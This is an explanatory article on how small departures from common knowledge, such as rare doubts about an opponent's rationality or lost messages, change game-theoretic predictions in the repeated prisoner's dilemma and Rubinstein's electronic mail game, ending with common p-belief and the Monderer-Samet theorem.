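# How small departures from common knowledge of rationality overturn game-theoretic predictions

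## What is common knowledge of rationality, and what is predicted from it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of its best-known models, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximize their own payoff both defect and get 0, though they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

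Now suppose the same two people play a fixed number of rounds, say a hundred, seeing after each round what the other did and adding up their payoffs. The standard prediction is that both defect in every round, however many rounds there are, even though cooperation might seem possible because a player can answer a defection in round 7 with a defection in round 8. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, recall that until recently theorists regarded always defecting as the only "correct" solution. But Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a one-in-a-thousand doubt about whether the opponent is a calculating player can overturn this prediction if the game is long enough.

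The doubt undermines the prediction because it depends on what the two players know about each other, as well as on their being rational. Game theorists usually make the strong assumption that the game and both players' rationality are common knowledge.

### Best replies and rationality

A formal game consists of players, each with a set of actions and a utility function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The numbers represent whatever the player cares about. In a game with several moves, players choose strategies instead of actions. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice at every point where the player might have to move.

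Suppose Ann chooses between *u* and *d* while Bob chooses between *l* and *r*. Both get 3 from the pair (*u*, *l*), both get 1 from (*d*, *r*), and both get nothing otherwise. If Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either action, *u* is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 to her and *d* is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. A best reply to a belief is an action with the highest expected utility given that belief, so *u* is Ann's best reply here. It is still a best reply whenever she gives *l* a probability of at least one quarter.

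In game theory, a player is rational if she chooses a best reply to her beliefs, even if those beliefs are false or her aims are peculiar. A Nash equilibrium requires more, because each player's action must be a best reply to what the others actually do. Both (*u*, *l*) and (*d*, *r*) are Nash equilibria of Ann and Bob's game, but rationality alone does not determine which one they should play, or even guarantee that they will play either.

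A larger game, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), makes it easier to see what rationality does imply. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob: *l* | Bob: *c* | Bob: *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: *x* | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: *y* | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: *z* | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob always does better with *l* than with *r*, so *r* is not a best reply to any belief, and a rational Bob never plays it. *z* is a best reply for Ann only if she thinks *r* is fairly likely. If she is rational and knows that Bob is too, she rules out *r* and therefore doesn't play *z*. No other actions can be eliminated. The remaining actions, *x* and *y* for Ann and *l* and *c* for Bob, are called rationalizable because they survive repeated deletion of actions that are not a best reply to any belief about the other player's remaining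 actions.

Deleting *r* required only that Bob be rational, while deleting *z* required Ann to know that he is. More rounds of deletion require more levels of such knowledge. The general theorem is that players who are rational, and commonly believe one another to be rational, choose only actions that survive every round of deletion. They need not reach a Nash equilibrium. For example, Ann may play *x* because she expects *l*, while Bob plays *c* because he expects *y*. Both choices are reasonable given these expectations, but both expectations are wrong, and each player gets 1.

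### Common knowledge

Common knowledge of a fact means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Finite-order knowledge means that this chain holds only up to some finite number of steps. The difference can change what people do, as in a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells.

Two of the guests at a barbecue, Ruth and Leo, have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but Ruth and Leo can see each other's, so both know that at least one guest is messy. Ruth does not know that Leo knows this, because her own face might be clean, in which case Leo would see only clean faces. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy guest has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. If Ruth had been clean, Leo would have concluded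 from the announcement that he was messy and wiped his face. Since he did not, Ruth works out that she is messy. Leo reasons the same way about himself, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

The cook told the guests something each of them already knew, but because he told them all together, a fact that everyone knew became one that everyone knew that everyone knew, and so on without end, which makes it common knowledge. With ten messy guests, the chain "everyone knows that everyone knows" already holds for nine steps before the cook speaks, yet no guest can work out whether her own face is messy without his announcement.

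In symbols, let $K(E)$ be the event that everyone knows $E$, and let $K^n(E)$ be the result of applying $K$ to $E$ $n$ times over. Knowledge of order $n$ is $K^n(E)$, and common knowledge of $E$ is the infinite conjunction

$$K^1(E) \cap K^2(E) \cap K^3(E) \cap \cdots$$

A fact can be common knowledge without anyone working through this list. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) gives an equivalent definition using public events, which cannot happen without everyone knowing they have happened. A fact is common knowledge if a public event has occurred that guarantees everyone knows the fact. The cook's announcement, made in front of the whole table, is such an event.

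### Two assumptions that travel together

Kreps and colleagues describe the usual assumption as common knowledge that "both are rational players playing precisely the game specified above". This combines two separate assumptions. Common knowledge of the game covers the payoffs, the available actions and the number of rounds, while common knowledge of rationality covers how the players choose, given that game.

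Common knowledge of rationality can fail while common knowledge of the game holds, and vice versa. Two rational players, each certain that the other is rational, may still be unsure how many rounds they will play. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages...* is entirely about this kind of uncertainty. Conversely, the payoffs and the number of rounds may be common knowledge while one player still doubts whether the other will play rationally.

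Theorists often model a doubt about rationality as a doubt about payoffs. The device goes back to Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Harsanyi pointed out that if you are unsure whether your opponent has a certain strategy available, you may as well suppose that he has it but might get so terrible a payoff from it that he would never use it. The same device works for players who follow a fixed plan, such as tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. In the main model of Kreps and colleagues, there is a small probability that one player can only play tit-for-tat. In a footnote they offer another version, in which this player can choose any strategy but, with the same small probability, has payoffs that make tit-for-tat his best choice whatever the opponent does. Their conclusions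 still hold, with slightly longer proofs. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, also put their doubt into the payoffs.

In the payoff version, all the players are rational, and everyone can know this. They only lack common knowledge of one player's payoffs. One can describe this as a failure of common knowledge of rationality or of common knowledge of the game, and the choice is partly a matter of convention.

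A tit-for-tat player and a player who enjoys cooperating when the other cooperates too both have unusual payoffs, but the tit-for-tat player is much further from the original game. Enjoying mutual cooperation changes only one number in the payoff table for a single round. No set of single-round payoffs, added up at the end, can produce a tit-for-tat player, because what this player wants in round 8 depends on what the opponent did in round 7.

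### Types and priors

Doubt about payoffs is hard to model because it creates a regress of beliefs. If I am unsure of your payoffs, my choice depends on what I think they are, on what I think you think mine are, on what I think you think I think yours are, and so on. Harsanyi saw this regress as the main reason the theory of games with uncertain payoffs had made so little progress, and he found a way to avoid writing it out.

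His solution was to imagine a lottery before the game begins. Chance draws a type for each player, which is a full description of what that player knows, wants and believes, including beliefs about the other players' types. Each player sees only her own type, but all of them know the probabilities of the draw, called the prior. The prior and the types together determine the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs, so nobody has to list those beliefs level by level.

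In the smallest useful example, one player, Row, has two possible types. With probability 0.999, Row is the standard type, who maximizes the sum of the payoffs given at the start. With probability 0.001, Row is a commitment type, who follows a fixed plan regardless of those payoffs, in this case tit-for-tat. The other player, Column, is always the standard type.

Row cooperates in the first round. What should Column now think? The commitment type cooperates for certain. Suppose Column expects the standard type to cooperate in the first round one time in ten. Bayes' rule then gives, for the probability that Row is the commitment type,

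$$\frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.1} \approx 0.0099,$$

so that a chance of one in a thousand has become about one in a hundred. The size of the step depends entirely on that "one time in ten". Had Column expected the standard type never to cooperate, a single cooperative move would have made her certain that she faced tit-for-tat. Had she expected the standard type always to cooperate, she would have learned nothing. And Row, if he is the standard type, can do this arithmetic as well as she can.

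This set-up still assumes a good deal of common knowledge. Row knows that Column's doubt is exactly one in a thousand, Column knows that Row knows it, and so on. Dekel and Gul make the general point that the very definition of common knowledge presupposes a model that the players themselves commonly know, and ask what could justify that assumption. Harsanyi's method lets a theorist relax one piece of common knowledge at a time, but not eliminate common knowledge altogether.

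### Three rounds, solved from the end

Without the lottery, and when both assumptions hold fully, backward induction solves the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This method works from the last move of a game to the first, assuming a best choice at every point. Three rounds are enough to show how it works.

The reasoning starts with round 3, which is the last, so only that round's payoffs matter. Against a cooperator, a player gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Both players therefore defect in round 3, whatever happened in rounds 1 and 2.

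In round 2, each player can foresee that both will defect in round 3 whatever she does now, so round 3 is worth 0 to her. Only the round 2 payoffs can affect her choice. Defecting earns her 1.5 rather than 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects, so both defect. The same reasoning applies in round 1, because the two later rounds are worth 0 whatever she does. Each player finishes with 0, whereas three rounds of cooperation would have given each of them 3.

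The argument requires more knowledge as the number of rounds grows. Rationality alone is enough for the players to defect in round 3. In round 2, a player must also know that her opponent is rational, or she could not be sure that he will defect in round 3 regardless of what she does now. In round 1, she must also know that he knows she is rational, because his defection in round 2 depends on that knowledge. A game of a hundred rounds requires ninety-nine such levels of knowledge. No finite game strictly needs common knowledge of rationality, but theorists assume it because it covers games of any length.

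The argument also requires players to keep believing each other rational after a move that no rational player was supposed to make. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. But theorists disagree about what his premise means once somebody has made a surprising move. This disagreement matters less for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kreps and colleagues note that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, both players defect in every round they actually play, so a theorist who distrusts backward induction but accepts Nash equilibrium makes the same prediction.

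### What a discontinuity is

Game theorists know that real players don't satisfy these assumptions. They usually hope that the assumptions are nearly true, and that this makes the predictions nearly right.

Predictions often survive small doubts about the opponent's rationality. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such doubts make no difference to a standard player, because defecting is best whatever the opponent does. In the game with *u* and *d*, Ann plays *u* if she is sure that Bob will choose *l*, and she still does if she is 99.9 per cent sure. These predictions are continuous, meaning that any change in the predicted behaviour shrinks to zero as the doubt does. Since each step of the backward induction above favoured defecting by at least 0.5, one would expect the prediction for the repeated game to be continuous too.

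Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the doubt about rationality, with $\varepsilon = 0$ for common knowledge. A prediction is discontinuous at zero if the behaviour predicted for positive $\varepsilon$ stays far from the behaviour predicted for $\varepsilon = 0$, even as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero. In repeated games the number of rounds also matters, so the test is whether a doubt of fixed size, however small, substantially changes play once the game is long enough.

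Many games have several predicted outcomes, so a little doubt can break continuity in two ways. It might add outcomes that the exact theory excluded, or remove outcomes that it allowed. Dekel and Gul treat these as separate tests of a solution concept. The first requires that any outcome the concept allows in some game very close to the exact game also be allowed in the exact game. The second requires that every outcome predicted for the exact game remain a prediction in all the games close to it.

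The predictions then depend on what "close" to common knowledge means, and there is more than one reasonable way to measure it. One measure is the probability of an odd type, as in the example with Row and Column. Another is the number of steps of "she knows that he knows" that are true before the chain breaks. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, used the length of the chain and found that even a very long one can leave the players in a situation quite unlike common knowledge. *The e-mail game phenomenon* (2013) uses the term "strategic discontinuity" for cases in which two types have arbitrarily close beliefs about beliefs but act very differently.

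## Why does the electronic mail game defeat coordination?

Rubinstein based his game on a puzzle about computer networks, the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978). Two divisions of an army occupy hilltops on either side of a valley held by the enemy. If both attack at dawn, they win, but a division that attacks alone suffers a disastrous defeat. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

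In the version of the story in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996), only the general on the north hill knows whether the enemy is unprepared. If the enemy is unprepared, North sends South an order to attack. South can't attack without the order, because for all he knows the enemy is ready. North can't attack until he hears that South has the order, so South sends a confirmation. But South doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and if it didn't, North will stay where he is. So South needs a confirmation of his confirmation, and so on. If the generals insist on never attacking alone, they never attack, whatever system of messages they agree on.

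In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses explain that the generals need common knowledge, and prove that unreliable messages cannot create it. The messy guests at the barbecue needed only a finite chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows", with one step for each messy guest, but no finite chain is long enough for the generals.

Never attacking alone is a strict requirement, so Morris and Shin ask what happens if the generals accept a small risk of it. The army could order North to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and South to attack whenever he has received at least one message. North then attacks alone only if his first messenger fails to arrive. If that happens one time in a hundred, the joint attack goes ahead on 99 per cent of the mornings when the enemy is unprepared. This largely solves the problem for generals who obey orders,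 or computers that run a fixed program. Rubinstein's game shows why the problem returns when each general decides for himself.

### The game

Ann (player 1) and Bob (player 2) each choose *A* or *B*. Chance determines whether the state is *a* or *b*, and each state has its own payoff table. They do best if both choose *A* in state *a* and both choose *B* in state *b*. The tables list Ann's payoff first.

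| State *a* | Bob: *A* | Bob: *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: *A* | M, M | 0, −L |
| Ann: *B* | −L, 0 | 0, 0 |

| State *b* | Bob: *A* | Bob: *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: *A* | 0, 0 | 0, −L |
| Ann: *B* | −L, 0 | M, M |

Each player receives M if both choose the right action for the state, and a player who chooses *B* alone loses L, where L > M > 0. *A* is the safe choice because its payoff is never below 0. State *b* has probability *p* < 1/2. If the state were common knowledge, playing *A* in state *a* and *B* in state *b* would be an equilibrium, and both players would always receive M.

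Only Ann learns the state. In state *b* her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's, and each computer then answers every message it receives. Each message has the same small probability ε of being lost, so the exchange is certain to stop eventually. Each player then sees on their screen how many messages their own computer has sent, and chooses *A* or *B*. Neither can see the other's screen, send an extra message or hold one back.

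| Ann's screen | Bob's screen | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | State *a*, so no message | 1 − p |
| 1 | 0 | Ann's first message went astray | pε |
| 1 | 1 | Bob's first reply went astray | p(1 − ε)ε |
| 2 | 1 | Ann's second message went astray | p(1 − ε)²ε |

The table continues this way indefinitely, with higher numbers meaning longer chains of knowledge. When Ann's screen shows 1, she knows that the state is *b*. When it shows 2, she also knows that Bob knows it, because his reply has reached her. When it shows 17, the chain "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows..." holds for 33 steps.

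### The proof

Rubinstein proved that the game has only one equilibrium in which Ann plays *A* in state *a*, and that in this equilibrium both players choose *A* whatever number their screens show. The proof is by induction on these numbers, starting from 0.

If Ann's screen shows 0, the state is *a*, and she plays *A* by assumption.

If Bob's screen shows 0, either the state is *a* or the state is *b* and Ann's first message went astray. In state *a*, where Ann plays *A*, Bob gets M from *A* and −L from *B*. In state *b* he gets 0 from *A* and at most M from *B*. Weighting these payoffs by the probabilities in the table, he prefers *A* if

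$$(1-p)M > -(1-p)L + p\varepsilon M.$$

This always holds, because 1 − *p* is greater than *p*, which is greater than *p*ε. With *p* = 0.49 and ε = 0.01, for example, Bob is 99 per cent sure that the state is *a*.

If Ann's screen shows 1, she knows that the state is *b* and that no reply has come. Either her message went astray, which has probability ε, or it arrived and Bob's reply went astray, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Bob never got her message is

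$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}.$$

This is slightly more than one half, because Bob's reply could go astray only if Ann's message had arrived. If the message didn't arrive, Bob's screen shows 0 and he plays *A*. Even if Ann were certain that Bob would play *B* after getting her message, *B* would be worth at most

$$\frac{-L + (1-\varepsilon)M}{2-\varepsilon}$$

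to her. Since L is greater than M, this is negative, while *A* gives her 0 for certain. She plays *A*.

If Bob's screen shows 1, he also knows that the state is *b*, but he has received no answer to his reply to Ann. With probability 1/(2 − ε) the reply never reached her, in which case her screen shows 1 and, by the previous step, she plays *A*. Bob's calculation is then the same as hers, so he plays *A* too. By the same argument, Ann plays *A* when her screen shows 2, so Bob does too when his shows 2, and so on for every number.

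If M = 1, L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, a player with an unanswered message believes there is a 50.25 per cent chance that the message was lost. *B* is then worth at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 1.1, or about −0.055, whether the player's screen shows 1, 17 or 1,000. A more reliable network hardly helps, because as ε shrinks towards zero, the chance that the message was lost approaches one half and the most that *B* can be worth rises only to −0.05.

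A player gives their last message only about an even chance of having arrived, even though messages almost always arrive. The exchange stops only when a message is lost, so a player who sees a final number knows that one was lost, but not whether it was their own last message or the reply to it. How rarely messages are lost has almost no effect on the relative likelihood of these two cases.

With even odds, the better action depends on whether L exceeds M. It does here, so *A* is the risk-dominant action in state *b*, meaning the best action for a player who thinks the other equally likely to choose either. If L were 0.9 instead of 1.1, *B* could be worth as much as 0.045 to Ann when her screen shows 1, and the proof would fail there. It would then be an equilibrium for Ann to play *B* whenever the state is *b* and for Bob to play it after a single message. A larger L makes *B* less attractive.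 Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) go through the argument in *Rubinstein's Proof* with M = 2 and L = 4, which makes *B* worth less than −1 whatever number the screen shows.

### The equilibrium that the proviso excludes

The proof assumed that Ann plays *A* in state *a*. This is natural, but her payoffs don't quite require it. If she is certain that Bob will play *B*, she gets 0 in state *a* whichever action she takes. So there is another equilibrium in which both players always choose *B*, earning 0 in state *a* and M in state *b*. They ignore the messages, as they do when they always choose *A*, but they earn less on average because state *b* is less likely.

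A small change in the payoffs removes this equilibrium. As Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018) point out in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, it is enough that the players get a negative payoff when both play *B* in state *a*. In Morris and Shin's military version, an attack on a prepared enemy always fails, so North does not attack in that case, whatever he expects South to do, and the proof needs no extra condition.

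### Seventeen messages

When the state is *b*, Ann's screen reaches 17 if the first 32 messages all arrive. With ε = 0.01, this happens about 72 per cent of the time. Yet Ann and Bob never play *B*, so they earn nothing in that state.

Rubinstein considered this result paradoxical. He asked what you would do if the number on your screen were 17, and found it hard to imagine a player not choosing *B* when L is only slightly greater than M and messages rarely go astray. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines the generals explaining to the Queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". He also notes that people in experiments often choose *B* after only a few messages.

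The proof relaxes common knowledge of the state but keeps common knowledge of rationality. It relies more heavily on the second assumption as the message counts rise, much as backward induction does in a longer repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ann's choice at a count of 1 requires her to be sure that Bob is rational, and Bob's choice at 1 requires him to be sure that she is sure of this. Lederman would give up common knowledge of rationality. He shows that for any finite number of these levels, rational players can still coordinate on *B*, for instance because each general once suspected the other of being a fanatic who would attack regardless. This suspicion need not be small, however, and in his worked example one type of player thinks the opponent is 60 per cent likely to be irrational. Other theorists attribute the paradox to limits on how many steps people reason, or deny that a high message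 count is really close to common knowledge.

### Why fewer confirmations are better

Suppose the network allows only one message. Ann expects no reply, so she learns nothing from not getting one, and she thinks it 99 per cent likely that her message arrived. If Bob plays *B* when he receives it, her expected payoff from *B* is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.979. They then coordinate on *B* 99 per cent of the time when the state is *b*.

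If the network also lets Bob's computer send a confirmation but Ann doesn't receive one, she again faces roughly even odds that Bob never got her message, and she plays *A*. She therefore plays *B* only after a confirmation, so coordinating on *B* now requires two messages to arrive instead of one.

De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, sets out the general case. If messages must stop at a deadline, there is an equilibrium in which messages affect the players' choices, and each player chooses *B* only after receiving every message that could have reached them. If the deadline allows *n* messages, the players coordinate on *B* in state *b* with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, the probabilities are as follows:

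| Most messages possible | Chance that both play *B* in state *b* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| No limit | 0 |

Each extra confirmation lengthens the chain of knowledge if it arrives, but it is also one more message that can get lost. Bob would prefer to limit the exchange to a single message, because he then plays *B* only when he is sure that Ann will. Ann would prefer a limit of two, because the confirmation gives her the same certainty and leaves the risk with Bob. Any longer exchange is worse for both players than one of these limits.

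De Jaegher sees a similar concern behind the postal acceptance rule in contract law. Under this rule, a person who accepts an offer by letter is bound once they post it, without waiting to hear that it arrived. If acceptance took effect only on acknowledgement, each side might want an acknowledgement of the last acknowledgement, and no contract would ever become valid.

### Other changes that restore coordination

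A mediator can also avoid the problem. Suppose a mediator learns the state and, if it is *b*, writes separately to Ann and Bob, who send no replies. A player who gets the letter believes with probability 1 − ε that the other got one too. Playing *B* on receiving a letter is then an equilibrium as long as ε is below M/(M + L), which is about 0.48 in the running example. Even when both letters arrive, neither player knows that the other knows the state. They coordinate with a chain of knowledge one step long, whereas in Rubinstein's game 33 steps are not enough. So whether people coordinate depends on how likely each player thinks the other is to act, not on the length of the chain.

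The odds also change if one player's messages are more reliable than the other's. Dimitri (2004) studied this case, which De Jaegher (2008) summarizes in *"Need to Know" Versus "Spread the Word"*. Suppose one in a thousand of Ann's messages is lost and one in a hundred of Bob's. If Ann gets no reply to her first message, there is about a 9 per cent chance that her message was lost and a 91 per cent chance that Bob's reply was. *B* is then worth about 0.81 to her if Bob plays it after one message, so both can play *B* without waiting for further confirmation. If Bob's messages are more reliable, the players can coordinate once a single confirmation has arrived. Rubinstein assumes equal loss rates, and his result depends on the two rates being fairly close.

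Grafenhofer and Kuhle let each player observe the number on the other's screen directly but imperfectly. In the military story, a general might watch his messenger get safely across the first valley, or see somebody enter the other camp. If these observations are accurate enough, equilibria with *B* return. In some of them, one player relies mainly on her own number and the other relies mainly on his observation of hers, so each can easily predict what the other will do. Always choosing *A* also remains an equilibrium, so accurate observation doesn't guarantee coordination on *B*.

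Changing who bears the loss has the same effect, even if the messages work exactly as Rubinstein described. In his game, a player who chooses *A* loses nothing when the other chooses *B* alone. Suppose instead that in state *b* both lose L whenever only one of them chooses *B*, as two generals might if they cared equally about the whole army. When Ann's screen shows 1, she still thinks it slightly more likely than not that Bob never heard from her. If Bob plays *B* after one message, her expected payoff from *B* is still −0.055, but her expected payoff from *A* falls to −0.547 because she shares the loss if Bob attacks without her. So she plays *B*, and the arrangement that Morris and Shin proposed for obedient generals becomes an equilibrium for generals who decide for themselves. Doubt about the last message therefore prevents coordination only because a player can avoid the loss by choosing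 *A*.

### When the players choose whether to reply

In Rubinstein's game, the players' computers reply automatically. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, made communication voluntary but had it lower the players' payoffs, and found several equilibria. In one, the players ignore messages. In another, Ann sends a single message and both play *B* if it arrives. Others involve long strings of confirmations, because a player who expects the other to wait for a fifth message has reason to take part in the whole exchange. Requiring evolutionary stability, meaning that a population playing one way can resist a few newcomers playing another, eliminates the equilibrium in which players ignore messages but not the ones with long exchanges.

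De Jaegher's 2007 paper eliminates the long exchanges by letting players send a confirmation even when they have received nothing. To deter such false confirmations, a player who detects one must respond by choosing *A*. She must also keep replying as if nothing were wrong, since a sudden silence would warn the sender to avoid the loss by choosing *A* too. But replying lowers her payoff, and it brings her no benefit once she intends to play *A* in state *b*, so the threat is not credible. She should also treat a false confirmation as an invitation to play *B*, because sending one lowers the sender's payoff and the only sensible reason to do so is the hope of still coordinating on *B*. Among equilibria of this kind, only those with exchanges of one or two messages survive this reasoning.

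This result is reassuring, but it depends on the details of the communication. Morris (2002) found in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's conclusion survives when messages are timed more realistically, and may survive even when players choose whether to communicate.

### More than two players

Morris also extended the result to larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once. As De Jaegher's 2008 paper describes the set-up, acting together is worthwhile only if enough people join in, and each meeting brings together a random sample too small to act by itself. Those present learn whether the previous meeting's message got through. If the loss from acting with too few others is large enough, nobody ever acts.

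De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, reaches a different conclusion by letting every player write to every other. With three players, someone who misses the original message may still hear the news from the third player. If one message in a hundred is lost, the chance of missing the news by both routes is about one in five thousand. When the players treat either route as good enough, extra messages act as backups, and a later deadline can make joint action more likely. Coles and Shorrer (2012), in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, find that groups can also coordinate when messages to different people tend to arrive or get lost together, because a few confirmations can then reassure a player that the rest of the group has heard too.

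Larger groups can also get stuck in inefficient equilibria that two players can't. De Jaegher (2008) describes equilibria in which everyone waits to hear from more people than the task requires, or from one particular person who knows nothing special, only because everyone expects the others to wait. In *Three is a crowd*, De Jaegher and Rosenkranz (2009) find that the arguments that rule out wasteful exchanges between two players don't rule them out in larger groups, which may therefore need formal rules about who reports to whom.

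## When is nearly common knowledge good enough?

The length of a chain of "she knows that he knows" is a poor guide to what people will do, so theorists have proposed several other definitions of "almost common knowledge". The prediction for the game with exact common knowledge holds under some of these definitions and fails under others. The most useful one keeps the endless chain but replaces knowledge with high-probability belief at every step.

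### Common p-belief

A player *p*-believes an event if she gives it probability at least *p*. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on without end. If $B^p(E)$ is the event that everyone *p*-believes $E$, then $E$ is common *p*-belief when

$$C^p(E) = B^p(E) \cap B^p(B^p(E)) \cap B^p(B^p(B^p(E))) \cap \cdots$$

is true. With *p* = 1, this is essentially ordinary common knowledge.

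*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives an equivalent definition of common *p*-belief that doesn't require checking infinitely many levels one by one. Call an event *F* *p*-evident if everyone gives *F* probability at least *p* whenever *F* happens. Then *E* is common *p*-belief if some *p*-evident event has happened that guarantees everyone *p*-believes *E*. A *p*-evident event is a slightly unreliable version of the cook's announcement at the barbecue, which nobody at the table could miss.

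This is enough because when such an *F* happens, it guarantees that everyone *p*-believes *E*. Everyone also *p*-believes *F*, so everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes *E*. Repeating this step gives every higher level. The converse holds because $C^p(E)$ is itself *p*-evident and can serve as *F*. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) extended the equivalence to players who can receive a continuum of signals.

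For example, take the mediator who writes to both Ann and Bob in state *b*, and suppose one letter in a hundred goes astray. Let *F* be the event that both letters arrive. A player who receives a letter thinks it 99 per cent likely that the other has one too, so *F* is 0.99-evident. When both letters arrive, both players are certain that the state is *b*, so state *b* is common 0.99-belief.

### Monderer and Samet's theorem

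A Nash equilibrium is strict if any player who alone switches to another action does worse. When the state is known to be *b*, both playing *B* is a strict equilibrium, because a player who switches to *A* gets 0 instead of M. A player who would do worse by switching when she is certain of the others' actions would also do worse when she is nearly certain. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever she assigns probability at least *p* to the others playing their equilibrium actions. With finitely many players and actions, every strict equilibrium is *p*-dominant for some *p* below 1.

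Suppose the players are unsure whether they are playing a particular game *G*. Monderer and Samet showed that if *G* has a *p*-dominant equilibrium, the larger game that includes this uncertainty has an equilibrium in which everyone plays their actions from that *p*-dominant equilibrium whenever it is common *p*-belief that the payoffs are those of *G*. If such common *p*-belief is very likely for *p* close to 1, the players very probably behave as they would under common knowledge.

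*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) sets out the short proof in three steps. Let *C* be the event that the players have common *p*-belief that the payoffs are those of *G*.

1. Require every player who *p*-believes *C* to play her part in the old equilibrium.
2. Let everyone else choose freely, and take any equilibrium of this restricted game.
3. Remove the requirement. A player who was bound by it gives probability at least *p* to *C*, and whenever *C* is true all the others play their parts. Since the old equilibrium is *p*-dominant, her own part is a best reply, and she has no reason to change.

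The theorem guarantees that the old equilibrium remains possible (the second of Dekel and Gul's two tests of continuity), but not that people will play it.

Whether nearly common knowledge is good enough also depends on whether players clearly lose by switching actions. Morris and Shin describe a case where they don't. People choose from a continuum of actions, and each wants to be as close as possible to the others. Some conventions are better for society than others, and which one is best varies. Under common knowledge of which is best, there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows the best convention. Under common *p*-belief, however close *p* is to 1, the only equilibria in their example have people doing the same thing whatever would be best. A small doubt matters here because a player can respond to it with a small adjustment. If her loss is the square of her distance from the others,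 and she thinks them 99 per cent likely to choose 7 and 1 per cent likely to choose 3, her best choice is 6.96. The others then have reason to adjust to her choice, and so on.

### Why the mail game fails the test

In state *b*, a player who thinks the other will play *B* with probability *q* expects *q*M − (1 − *q*)L from *B* and 0 from *A*. So *B* is worth playing only if

$$q \ge \frac{L}{L+M}.$$

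This is above one half whenever L exceeds M. With M = 1 and L = 1.1, it is 0.524. But a player whose last message has had no answer gives only

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}$$

to its having arrived. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.4975, and even on a far more reliable network it stays below one half, so it never reaches 0.524.

The shortfall at a single step is enough to rule out common *p*-belief that the state is *b* for any *p* of one half or more. The screens can be listed in the order in which the exchange reaches them: Bob's 0, Ann's 1, Bob's 1, Ann's 2, and so on. If there were a *p*-evident event on which both players thought state *b* likely, one of its screens would come first in the list. That screen can't be Bob's 0, because Bob then thinks the state is almost certainly *a*. If it is any later screen, the player who sees it thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other's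 screen is one place earlier in the list, which is outside the event. That player therefore gives the event a probability below one half, so the event can't be *p*-evident.

Comparing the two numbers also explains why some changes restored coordination. The next table gives the highest *p* for which state *b* can be common *p*-belief and the confidence a player needs before choosing *B*. The loss rate is 1 per cent unless stated otherwise.

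| Version of the game | Highest *p* | Confidence needed | Can they play *B*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's, with L = 1.1 | 0.4975 | 0.524 | No |
| The same, with L = 0.9 | 0.4975 | 0.474 | Yes |
| Only 0.1% of Ann's messages go astray | 0.91 | 0.524 | Yes |
| A single message and no reply | 0.99 | 0.524 | Yes |
| Two letters from a mediator | 0.99 | 0.524 | Yes |
| Both players bear the loss | 0.4975 | 0.344 | Yes |

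Morris (1999) proved in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that the test is exact for games of this kind. Suppose there are two actions, and some types find *A* best whatever the other player does. The first round of elimination deletes *B* for these types. The second deletes *B* for anyone who thinks the other player is too unlikely to still be willing to play it, and each further round adds one more level of belief to the requirement. *B* survives every round only for players who are confident enough that the favourable payoffs are common *q*-belief, where *q* is the confidence *B* requires. There is also an equilibrium in which all of these players choose *B*.

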